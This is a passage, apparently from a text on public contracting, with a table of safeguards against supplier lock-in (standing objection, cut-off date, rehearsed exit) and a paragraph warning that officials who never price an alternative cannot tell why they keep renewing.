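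| Standing objection | The customer could leave, or a court or regulator could act in time | The supplier carries on and the customer keeps paying |
| Cut-off date | The first contract also fixes the price of a handover | Rivals make better offers but lose because moving costs too much |
| Rehearsed exit | Losing the service would quickly harm people | The customer keeps postponing the rehearsal, or it takes longer each year |

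Officials may keep renewing because the supplier is good, so a long series of renewals does not by itself mean that the device has failed. But if they have not priced an alternative for five years, they do not know whether they are renewing for that reason or because they can no longer leave.
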